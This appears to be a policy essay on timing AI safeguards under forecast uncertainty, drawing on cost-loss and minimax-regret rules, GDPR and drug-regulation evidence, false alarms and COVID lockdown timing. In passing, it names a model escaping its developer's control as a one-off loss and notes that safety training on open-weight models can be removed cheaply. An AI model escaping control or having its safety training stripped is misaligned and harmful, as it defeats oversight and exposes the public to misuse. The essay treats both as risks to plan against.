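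Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research without more computers, or whether the gains will soon run out.

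This disagreement matters less when a safeguard against such systems is cheap. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the safeguard should start before 2029 under either forecast, because even Erdil's probability passes 10% by then. At a ratio of 0.3, it should still start before 2029 under Kokotajlo's forecast, but not until some time in the 2030s under Erdil's. This fits Erdil's view that it is too early to pause AI development, since a pause costs far more than a filter.

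### What a record of late forecasts justifies

If one kind of capability keeps arriving sooner than forecast, planners should move forecasts for similar capabilities forward. Suppose earlier capabilities arrived in two thirds of the predicted time. For the forecast with a 24-month median and a log-spread of 0.5, that correction moves the median to month 16 and the start date for a ratio of 0.1 from month 12.6 to month 8.4. Large misses in either direction are also a reason to widen the forecast, which moves the start date even earlier when the ratio is low.

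A forecast should be corrected for past errors only once. Todd's early forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, largely because it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. By the end of 2025 Todd had allowed for it, and later predictions were more accurate. The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates too. Subtracting a further year from its November forecast because "forecasts are always late" would count the same evidence twice.

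There is also less evidence here than the number of misses suggests. AI performance in mathematics, coding and software tasks beat expectations during the same acceleration, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones. They were also mostly about what models can do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. If models reach a test score earlier than forecast, that is weak evidence that actual harm will also come earlier than forecast.

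### Choosing a date without agreed probabilities

When experts disagree this much, a government may prefer to settle on an earliest and a latest plausible crossing date, *T*min and *T*max, without adopting anyone's probabilities. It can then apply the minimax regret rule. Regret is the loss from the chosen start date minus the loss from the date that would have been best in hindsight. Under the rule, the government picks the start date whose largest possible regret is smallest.

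As before, let *a* be the cost of each month early and *b* the cost of each month late. If the crossing comes at the latest date, the regret is *a* × (*T*max − *s*). If it comes at the earliest, the regret is *b* × (*s* − *T*min). Moving *s* reduces one and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

*s* = (*a* × *T*max + *b* × *T*min) / (*a* + *b*).

If *T*min is 6 months, *T*max is 60 months and *b* = 9*a*, the start date is month 11.4. The regret is then at most 48.6 months of restriction, whether the crossing comes in month 6 or month 60.

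The economist Charles Manski argues for this rule, minimax regret, in *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013). He says that analysts often give governments precise probabilities that the evidence cannot support, and that a decision based on them is only as credible as they are. Minimax regret doesn't require such probabilities. It keeps the largest shortfall from the best decision, across all the cases considered, as small as possible. It also accounts for the harm of acting too early as well as too late, whereas planning only for the worst case ignores the other cases. Manski does not regard it as the only reasonable rule.

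The two endpoints now replace the forecast in setting the start. Each month added to *T*min delays the start by 0.9 months, and each month added to *T*max delays it by 0.1. If the earliest plausible crossing is month 3 instead of month 6, the start moves from month 11.4 to month 8.7. A planner with a low-cost safeguard therefore still has to judge the early tail, by choosing a single date before which a crossing counts as impossible. The cost-loss rule also gives month 11.4 if every date between month 6 and month 60 is equally likely, so a planner who rejects probabilities starts at the same time as one who assumes a uniform distribution.

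If the crossing may never come, the late endpoint, *T*max, has no limit. The regret from starting early then has no limit either, and the formula postpones the safeguard forever. A review date solves this by limiting how much an early start can waste. If the government counts costs only up to a review in month 36, *T*max is in effect 36 and the formula sets the start at month 9.

### Precaution and its own risks

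The precautionary principle is the best-known advice for acting under scientific uncertainty. Governments adopted a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version rules out waiting for proof but does not determine when to act, because whether a measure is cost-effective depends on *c* and *H*. Stronger versions require protection whenever serious harm is possible, or require developers to prove that a product is safe.

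Under a strict version of this approach, a government minimises the largest total cost it could face, including what the safeguard costs after the crossing. The worst case is then always the earliest crossing, so the safeguard should start in month 6, whether it costs 1% or 90% of the harm it prevents.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that restrictions create risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, and a ban on nuclear power may lead to more pollution from coal. A principle that forbids every course with a serious risk therefore forbids both regulating and failing to regulate. Sunstein argues that people escape this contradiction only by overlooking some of the risks.

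If a biology filter on an AI model also hinders researchers who design vaccines, the restriction cost includes the illnesses those vaccines would have prevented. In the example, tripling *c* while *H* stays the same changes *a* from 1 to 3 and *b* from 9 to 7, which moves the minimax-regret date from month 11.4 to month 22.2. Sunstein still allows precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that the government also counts the precaution's costs and the risks it creates. That narrower principle suits a low-cost filter against pandemics better than a broad ban.

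### Fat tails

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) gives a mathematical argument for taking extreme outcomes seriously. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman showed that fat tails arise naturally when people estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data. The example above showed a similar effect on a small scale, where even odds on two log-spreads gave a start date close to that of the wider forecast.

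If the damage grows quickly enough, the average loss has no upper limit. Suppose the monthly harm is 1 unit with a probability of 90%, 10 units with 9%, 100 units with 0.9%, and so on without end. Each step adds 0.9 to the average. In the cost-loss rule, *H* would then be infinite and *c*/*H* zero, so every safeguard that reduces the harm should start today, regardless of its cost or the forecast for *T*.

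The economist Robert Pindyck replied in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinite result depends on assuming that the value of a loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. If that value has a maximum, the average loss is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. Pindyck adds that society faces several possible catastrophes, including nuclear and biological terrorism, and cannot spend most of its income preventing each one.

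Capping the harm in the example at 1,000 units gives an average of 3.7, and capping it at a million gives 6.4. A safeguard that costs 1 unit a month then has a cost-loss ratio of 0.27 or 0.16. The reply seems right about the calculation, since a planner has to state how bad the worst outcome is before using the tail to set a date. But the planner also has to include that outcome, because leaving out everything above 10 units would cut the average to 1.9 and raise the ratio to 0.53, which puts the start after the median.

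### Preparing for early and late arrival

Governments, companies and researchers also have to divide their effort between preparing for an early crossing and preparing for a late one. One argument for favouring the early case is that it leaves less time to fix omissions. If the crossing comes in 15 years, other people can do next decade what nobody does now, and they will know more about the models. Another argument is that if the crossing is close, few people will have prepared for it, so each contribution may make a larger difference.

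How to divide work between the early and late scenarios depends on how likely each is and how much good the work would do there. If early arrival has a 20% chance, as in Erdil's forecast for 2029, an extra month of work should go to the early scenario only if it would do more than four times as much good there as in the late one. At 50%, it needs to do only slightly more good there. The first few months of work on a neglected scenario usually achieve more than later ones, so a sensible plan will normally include work on both.

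The case for late arrival rests on investments that take years to pay off, such as training specialists, building a regulator or negotiating a treaty. A slow project is worthless if the crossing comes before it is finished, so its value should be discounted by the probability of that happening. A regulator that takes five years to build, with a 60% chance of a crossing before then, is still worth building if its benefits in the other 40% of cases are more than 2.5 times its cost.

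The philosopher Toby Ord defends planning for both early and late AI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that forecasts should spread over decades, and that even people known for short timelines leave substantial probability for much later dates. His median is 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world or at least double the rate of scientific progress. But he cannot rule it out within nine months, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Ord stresses that people should not use broad uncertainty to pick whichever timeline suits them. Governments should hedge against early AI while they build the institutions and treaties that need many years.

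An earlier paper by Ord on the timing of work against existential risks argues that some work is better left until the danger is near, because people can then see more clearly what they need. Other work is worth more if done early, such as setting the direction of a field, improving its methods, attracting more people, and doing tasks whose steps must follow one another. On this view, training the people who will write the test for a 2035 model should start now, even though they can draft the exact test later.

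Slow projects can be urgent even for someone who expects the threshold to be crossed late. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate must be started by 2030 to be in force by 2038. If it must instead be in force by the date when the chance of a crossing reaches 10%, and that date is 2030, negotiations should have begun in 2022. A government in that position needs an interim safeguard that it can introduce within months. It should also start negotiating the treaty, because there is a 90% chance that the crossing will come after 2030.

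## What early restrictions cost

The examples so far have assumed a value for *c*, the monthly restriction cost. Real restrictions have several costs to society, and some of them do not grow with each month that a safeguard is early.

| Cost | When society pays it |
|---|---|
| Setting up compliance systems | Once, at the start |
| Running those systems, and extra computing | Every month |
| Useful requests refused | Every month, in proportion to use |
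| New products delayed or abandoned | Every month, and sometimes for years after the rule ends |
| Advantage to large, established companies | Mostly at the start, though it may last |
| Badly designed rules | Every month until somebody changes them, even after the danger arrives |
| Credibility lost after a false alarm | Once, when people ignore the next warning |

Set-up costs matter less in choosing a start date than their size suggests. If the danger eventually comes, companies will have to pay them anyway, so starting later only postpones the payment. For example, the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. Setting one up from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,400 a year, according to *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply to the Act's critics by the Brussels think tank CEPS. At 5%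 interest, postponing the larger set-up cost by a year saves €16,500, less than a quarter of a year's maintenance. But if the danger never comes, the whole set-up cost is wasted, so it deserves more weight when it is doubtful that the danger will come.

### Compliance

Estimates of the AI Act's cost differ by a factor of ten or more, even when they start from the same study. In a study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. Starting from that study, Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, reached a much larger total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also predicted that a smaller company with a high-risk system would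 pay up to €400,000.

CEPS replied that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. That correction alone reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Many companies would pay less than 17% even on high-risk systems, because they already do some of what the Act requires, such as checking accuracy. Mueller's figure for smaller companies is easier to defend because it roughly matches the highest set-up cost of a quality-management system plus a year's maintenance. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out of their own estimate because they believed most AI companies already had such systems.

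According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, the European Commission originally expected companies to pay at most €10,000 to comply with the EU AI Act, but has since said that several of its estimates may be too low. Part of the reason is that the rules came before the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, warns that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities could raise compliance costs significantly. A rule that takes effect before its standards are ready can therefore cost more per month than the same rule introduced later.

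We can also use the proposal to make a rough estimate of *c*. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected postponing the high-risk rules to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The postponement is 16 months for some systems and 12 for others, so the saving is between €4 million and €17 million a month, or at most about four cents per EU resident. If administration were the only cost, the rules would be worth having once they prevented more than €17 million of expected harm a month. But the estimate leaves out the products that companies delay or abandon, which could cost far more.

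### Refused requests and extra computing

A filter against misuse requires little paperwork, and developers can measure its main drawbacks, which are the extra computing it needs and the harmless requests it blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a filter that uses separate AI models to screen users' requests and the main model's answers. The filter raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that sends only suspicious exchanges to the checks that need more computing. This version refuses 0.05% of real traffic and increases computing by about 1%.

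An improvement of that size justifies a much earlier start. Suppose computing were the only cost and the first filter had a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Cutting overhead to 1% would lower the ratio to about 0.004. Under the forecast with a 24-month median and a log-spread of 0.5, the start would then move from month 12.6 to month 6.4. A planner who expects such an improvement should not assume the first version's cost for every month of an early start. Some of the improvement may depend on starting early, since developers learn from real traffic which harmless requests a filter blocks.

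A filter with a low average refusal rate can still block a large share of a few users' requests. If biologists send 0.2% of all requests and receive all the mistaken refusals, a filter that mistakenly refuses 0.05% of all requests blocks a quarter of theirs. The harm depends on what those biologists were working on. Developers can reduce it by giving vetted researchers a less restricted version, which adds the work of checking who they are.

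### Products that never appear

The most detailed measurements of lost products come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Lawmakers passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018 with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The GDPR addressed an existing problem, so it did not come before the danger as an early restriction would, but it shows what can be lost while a broad digital rule is in force.

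The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS. For companies up to three years old, the fall was 30.3%. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, which suggests that some of it came from temporary confusion about the new rules. If investors moved money from the EU to the United States, the comparison overstates the EU's loss, because each moved deal counts as both an EU fall and an American rise. But a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

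The published paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects in the two years between the law's enactment and its start than afterward, although deals for consumer-facing companies did fall soon after enactment. A legislature may therefore be able to pass an AI rule well before it takes effect without causing much of the damage in the meantime.

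*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by Europeans, who could judge more easily whether a young company complied. This pattern suggests that uncertainty about the rules caused an important part of the loss of investment, and that clearer rules could reduce that loss.

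*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as steeply, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps.

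Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the same time. The number of apps had begun to fall more than a month before the GDPR took effect, including a drop of 116,654 in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable fall. The study had no control group that could separate the effect of Google's removals from that of the law.

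The reply seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It weakens the claim that fewer new apps appeared by less, although Google's stricter reviews may explain part of that decline too. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are direct evidence of lost products, but on a smaller scale than the headline figures, and they leave out developers who had already quit.

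The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' personal data, from a one-person app developer to Google. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, bind only a few large developers, so the paperwork they require could not drive thousands of small companies out of business. It could still hurt small companies that build products on those developers' models.

### When suppliers withdraw

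Medical implants are a well-measured example. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the chemical company DuPont, which had sold the raw material, after the implants' maker went bankrupt. Other large suppliers feared similar lawsuits and stopped selling to implant makers, which bought only a small share of the suppliers' output. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, even excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall.

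In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered four to five years later, but it never rose above its normal level to make up for the earlier drop. This suggests that many inventions were lost, not just delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any gains from safer products. A planner who expects a similar effect from a rule should count losses both while it is in force and for several years after it ends.

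The AI industry has a similar structure, since a few companies supply models to many others. If a liability law made a frontier developer responsible for every medical use of its model, the developer might ban medical uses, and many small health companies would lose their supplier. Galasso and Luo name AI as an area where this could happen. But liability does not always discourage invention. They cite two broader studies, one of them their own, which found that higher liability risk was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because companies developed safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later paper on medical devices, found that lawsuits did not slow companies' patenting and seemed to lead to safer devices. The implant case is therefore a better guide to rules that deter a few essential suppliers than to liability in general.

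### Permission before release

Some proposals would require developers to obtain approval before releasing a powerful model, as drug companies already do for medicines. In 1962, Congress began to require proof that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe, and removed the time limit on the regulator's decision. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new chemical compounds reaching the American market fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman weighed the useful drugs that patients missed against the money they saved on useless ones, and judged the net cost equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

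To rule out other causes, Peltzman used 15 years of earlier data to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He predicted about 41 a year, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. Fifteen data points are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Britain, which did not adopt the American law, provides a check. By 1966–71, American introductions had fallen by 54% relative to British ones, while Peltzman's model implies a fall of about 66%. Peltzman argues that the British comparison understates the effect, because many British drugs came from companies that also sold in America. Both methods indicate a large fall. The tax estimate is less informative about AI because it leaves out drug safety, the benefit closest to the purpose of an AI safeguard.

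Such restrictions also do more harm at some times than at others. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a vaccine by a month does far more harm during a pandemic than before it. Likewise, the monthly harm a planner measures from an AI restriction in a quiet year may be a poor guide to the harm it would do in an emergency.

A single approval standard can be too strict for some products and too lenient for others. In a standard drug trial, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for 25 deadly diseases to minimise the total expected harm to patients from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. The harm-minimising chance was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer,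 which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. An earlier version of the paper (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) put it at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

The cost-loss rule follows the same reasoning, which counts against imposing one start date on every use of a model. A filter on questions about dangerous pathogens and a ban on AI medical advice have very different costs, so they should start at different levels of forecast risk. But the drug calculation used detailed statistics on deaths and disability from each disease, and AI planners have no comparable data for *H*.

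Frontier AI laws that require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents do not stop a product from reaching the market, so Peltzman's results are more relevant to a licensing system than to these laws. A Cato Institute paper on state AI laws argues more broadly that the largest loss from regulation may be the projects nobody starts. It does not measure that loss for AI, and the historical cases suggest that its size depends heavily on whether a law blocks products or only adds requirements.

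### Who gains from compliance costs

Fixed costs favour large companies. A quality-management system that costs €330,000 equals a third of annual revenue for a company that earns €1 million a year, but only 0.03% for one that earns €1 billion. Customers may also prefer large suppliers because they expect them to handle the law better.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) observed this effect under the GDPR. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which outside companies supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the GDPR's start, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%.

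By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall, though in advertising, where regulators were most critical, use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. The harm seems to have been mostly temporary, but regulators imposed no fines on this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they saw little risk of punishment. The use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting effect. It is unclear whether the advantage would have faded under strict enforcement.

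Frontier AI laws that exempt smaller developers put the fixed costs on the largest companies, so their direct effect favors smaller developers. Large developers could still gain if business customers prefer suppliers with an established safety record, or if a growing rival has to build expensive security and testing systems just as it reaches the law's threshold. A revenue threshold also gives that rival a reason to stay just below it.

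### Do rules outlive their reasons?

A badly designed rule does most of its damage by staying in force for a long time. Suppose a rule wastes €10 million a month and has a 1% chance of being repealed each month. On average, it will last 100 months and waste €1 billion. If lawmakers raise the monthly chance of repeal to 4%, the expected waste falls to €250 million. Acting early is therefore much less risky when people can correct their mistakes.

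The economist Tyler Cowen draws a different lesson from the persistence of rules. In a post on 22 October 2026, he argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now, because much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive. He wrote that overregulation "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger". EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) points out that the post offered no data and did not define how much regulation would be too much.

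Cowen's argument is strongest if early rules make later ones heavier, for example by creating an agency that keeps extending its powers. Delay then reduces the total burden. The argument is weaker if heavy regulation is coming anyway, because overly cautious rules in 2040 would not help people harmed in 2027.

Light regulation can also lead to heavy regulation by allowing a disaster or a scare. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 drug law without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. American regulators had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, but doctors had received it for loosely regulated trials. The alarm was enough for Congress to pass much broader requirements. The proof-of-effectiveness rule that Peltzman criticised is still in force more than 60 years later. Someone who fears excessive AI regulation could therefore favour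 a modest early safeguard, to reduce the chance of an incident that makes lawmakers overreact.

AI rules have changed faster than Cowen's argument suggests. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump repealed it in January 2025, as the Cato Institute notes. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before they took effect. The European Commission can also revise the AI Act's list of high-risk uses without a new law, and the Act provides for regular evaluations. These cases show that governments can withdraw or delay AI rules, but not how often they will. An executive order is easier to repeal than a statute, and companies press harder for change before they have paid to comply. Once they have paid, some may want to keep a rule that their rivals would struggle to meet.

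A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that such laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers have to decide again once they know more. Supporters of a temporary law also need a majority to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until its opponents win a majority to repeal it.

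In the example of the rule that wastes €10 million a month, a three-year sunset clause cuts the rule's average life from 100 months to 30 if nobody renews it. If lawmakers renew it four times out of five without much thought, it lasts 69 months on average. Renewal can become a habit. The US Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2015. But temporary laws sometimes end on schedule, as the federal ban on assault weapons did in 2004 after ten years.

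Automatic expiry can remove an AI safeguard when it is still needed. Suppose a filter that imposes little burden starts in month 12.6 and expires three years later. Under the forecast with a median of 24 months and a log-spread of 0.5, there is a 92% chance that the crossing has happened by then. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, each month without the filter after the crossing does nine times as much harm to society as a month with an unnecessary filter. A compulsory review that keeps the filter unless lawmakers vote to remove it makes more sense here. Automatic expiry is better suited to a burdensome restriction on a danger that may never arrive.

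### After a false alarm

People may take a warning less seriously if the last one came to nothing. The best measurements of this effect come from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared areas of the United States with different shares of past false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than otherwise expected. AI warnings may work differently, because a tornado warning proves true or false within the hour, while a warning about a future model may remain unsettled for years.

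Credibility can be added to the formula for the start date. Suppose society loses a fixed amount, *M*, whenever a safeguard starts before the crossing, however short the gap. Waiting another month then gives the crossing a chance to come first, which would avoid that loss. In the combined rule, *M* is simply subtracted from the one-off loss *L*:

(*L* − *M*) × *h*(*s*) + *b* × *F*(*s*) / (1 − *F*(*s*)) = *c*.

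In the earlier example, with *c*/*H* at 0.1, a log-spread of 0.5 and an *L* worth 50 months of restriction, the best start was month 9.3. Adding a credibility loss, *M*, worth 20 months of restriction delays it only to month 10.3. Credibility would have to be worth more than the disaster to outweigh *L* altogether. A fixed *M* probably also exaggerates the problem, since few people will blame a government for a safeguard that came a month early.

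Governments and companies can also reduce *M* by stating the probability of danger when they announce a safeguard. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who received the probability of freezing along with advice on what to do made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who received only the advice. A company that turns on a filter when it sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous could publish that figure, so that people know from the start that the model is probably not dangerous.

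## What late safeguards cost

Some of the harm from a late safeguard grows with every month of delay and belongs in the exposure harm, *H*. The rest comes with the crossing and belongs in the one-off loss, *L*. A planner can tell them apart by asking whether another month without the safeguard would increase a given harm.

### Monthly harm and one-off losses

Fraud belongs in *H*. If a new model helps criminals steal $20 million a month, every month of delay costs another $20 million. Catastrophes can belong in *H* or *L*. If an attacker could use a model to start a pandemic in any month after the crossing, *H* includes the monthly chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. *L* covers disasters that happen immediately after the crossing, such as a model escaping its developer's control as soon as it can.

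Attackers can use their copies of published model weights for years, and a later safeguard cannot reach those copies. Suppose a model will do $10 million of harm a month for three years, until better tools replace it. Publishing it without protection commits society to the full $360 million loss on the day of release, even though the harm occurs monthly, so the loss from a single release belongs in *L*. If developers publish such a model every six months on average, each month of delay adds $60 million (a sixth of $360 million), and the harm belongs in *H*.

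Developers of open-weight models have to decide on some protections before training begins, long before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied protein models whose developers had removed dangerous data before training. AISI found that this was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. For language models, removing the safety training can cost as little as $200, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article by the think tank CFG.

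Fixing what people have already built can also cost more than building it safely. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite an estimate that cleaning up nuclear storage sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But some late fixes are easy. In 1978, American regulators restricted nitrites in bacon because these preservatives can form cancer-causing compounds. Producers changed their recipes, and within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the compounds. If the backlog grows while regulators wait, as it does with waste, the extra clean-up cost belongs in *H*. A fixed extra cost for redesigning a product already in use belongs in *L*.

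Delay may let an industry grow strong enough to resist rules. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. Such resistance mainly makes a rule take longer to pass, so lawmakers have to start earlier. Suppose a rule should be in force by month 12. Passing it takes six months if lawmakers start today, and each month they wait adds half a month of lobbying and lawsuits. They should start by month 4, but could wait until month 6 if resistance weren't growing. If the industry eventually becomes able to block the rule for good, society suffers a one-off loss. The deadline for preventing that loss may come before the crossing.

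A disaster can also push lawmakers to pass a hasty law, as the thalidomide scare may have done. Suppose an incident does $50 million of direct damage and has a 20% chance of leading to a rule that wastes $1 billion. The expected waste is $200 million, four times the direct damage. This waste belongs in *H* if the incident could happen in any month, and in *L* if the incident comes with the crossing.

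### Early warnings and false alarms

The best-known collection of case studies on late safeguards is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes by the European Environment Agency. The first volume, from 2001, covers asbestos, overfishing, mad cow disease and other dangers that governments were slow to act on despite early warnings. In a review with the same title, Maynard agreed that regulators should have paid more attention to some of the warnings, but found other cases less clear.

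All the cases in the first volume were misses. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Such a collection shows that long and harmful delays happen, but it cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right.

Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in the second volume, published in 2013. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. To count as one, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

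- a decision to plant extra corn in 1971, in fear of a crop disease
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- American reluctance to allow food irradiation

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had considered only part of the risk, or measures that reduced one risk but increased another.

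The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of EU precaution, attacked this count in an article published by Cambridge Network. It objected that the confidence threshold depends on the researchers' judgement, and that a scare can do harm even if no regulator acts. For example, fear of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. The second objection is sound, but it concerns harm from public alarm more than harm from premature rules.

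Four out of 88 is also a poor estimate of how often regulators raise false alarms. Most of the cases came from a few books that criticise regulation, so they are not a fair sample of rules. The uncertain cases could still turn out to be real risks or false alarms. Counting only the real risks and the confirmed false alarms gives four out of about 33, or 12%.

Regulators who almost never raise false alarms are probably waiting too long to act. If a safeguard has a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, they should act once the probability of danger reaches 10%, and most of their early actions will then look unnecessary in hindsight.

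Preparing for a pandemic that never comes can still be a reasonable decision, as the swine flu programme illustrates. In January 1976, a new flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at an American army base. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines. The pandemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. But the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its budget if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic. Including the harm from the vaccine would raise the 7% threshold.

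### One week in March 2020

In an epidemic, the harm from acting late can grow quickly. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used confirmed cases to estimate how fast England's first wave grew. Cases rose by about 21% a day at first and by about 6% a day after the government advised social distancing, then fell by about 4% a day after the lockdown. The researchers then simulated the epidemic with both measures introduced one or two weeks earlier.

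| Timing of both measures | Change in cases by 1 June | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | −74% | about 34,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | −93% | about 43,000 |

The percentages follow almost directly from the early growth rate. Cases that rise by 21% a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, so acting a week earlier leaves about a quarter as many. Compared with acting two weeks earlier, the first week of delay added about 9,000 deaths and the second another 34,000. A constant *H* would not reflect this increase.

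Delay also lengthened the restrictions. In the simulation, a lockdown that began a week earlier brought cases down in 35 days to the level that the actual lockdown took 69 days to reach. Waiting therefore increased restriction costs, contrary to the cost-loss rule's assumption that it reduces them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* similarly concludes that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It gives a lower estimate, about 23,000, of the deaths that locking down a week earlier would have avoided.

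The main objection is that the lockdown may not have stopped the growth in infections. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, refitted another team's model with weaker assumptions and found that new infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began. They reject any use of that model to calculate how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have avoided. Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method, but they too assume that government measures caused the slowdown. The objection applies more strongly to the lockdown than to the social distancing advice, which the simulation also moved earlier. If distancing caused most of the slowdown, giving the advice earlier could still have saved many lives, though fewer if people were staying at home because of the news rather than the advice.

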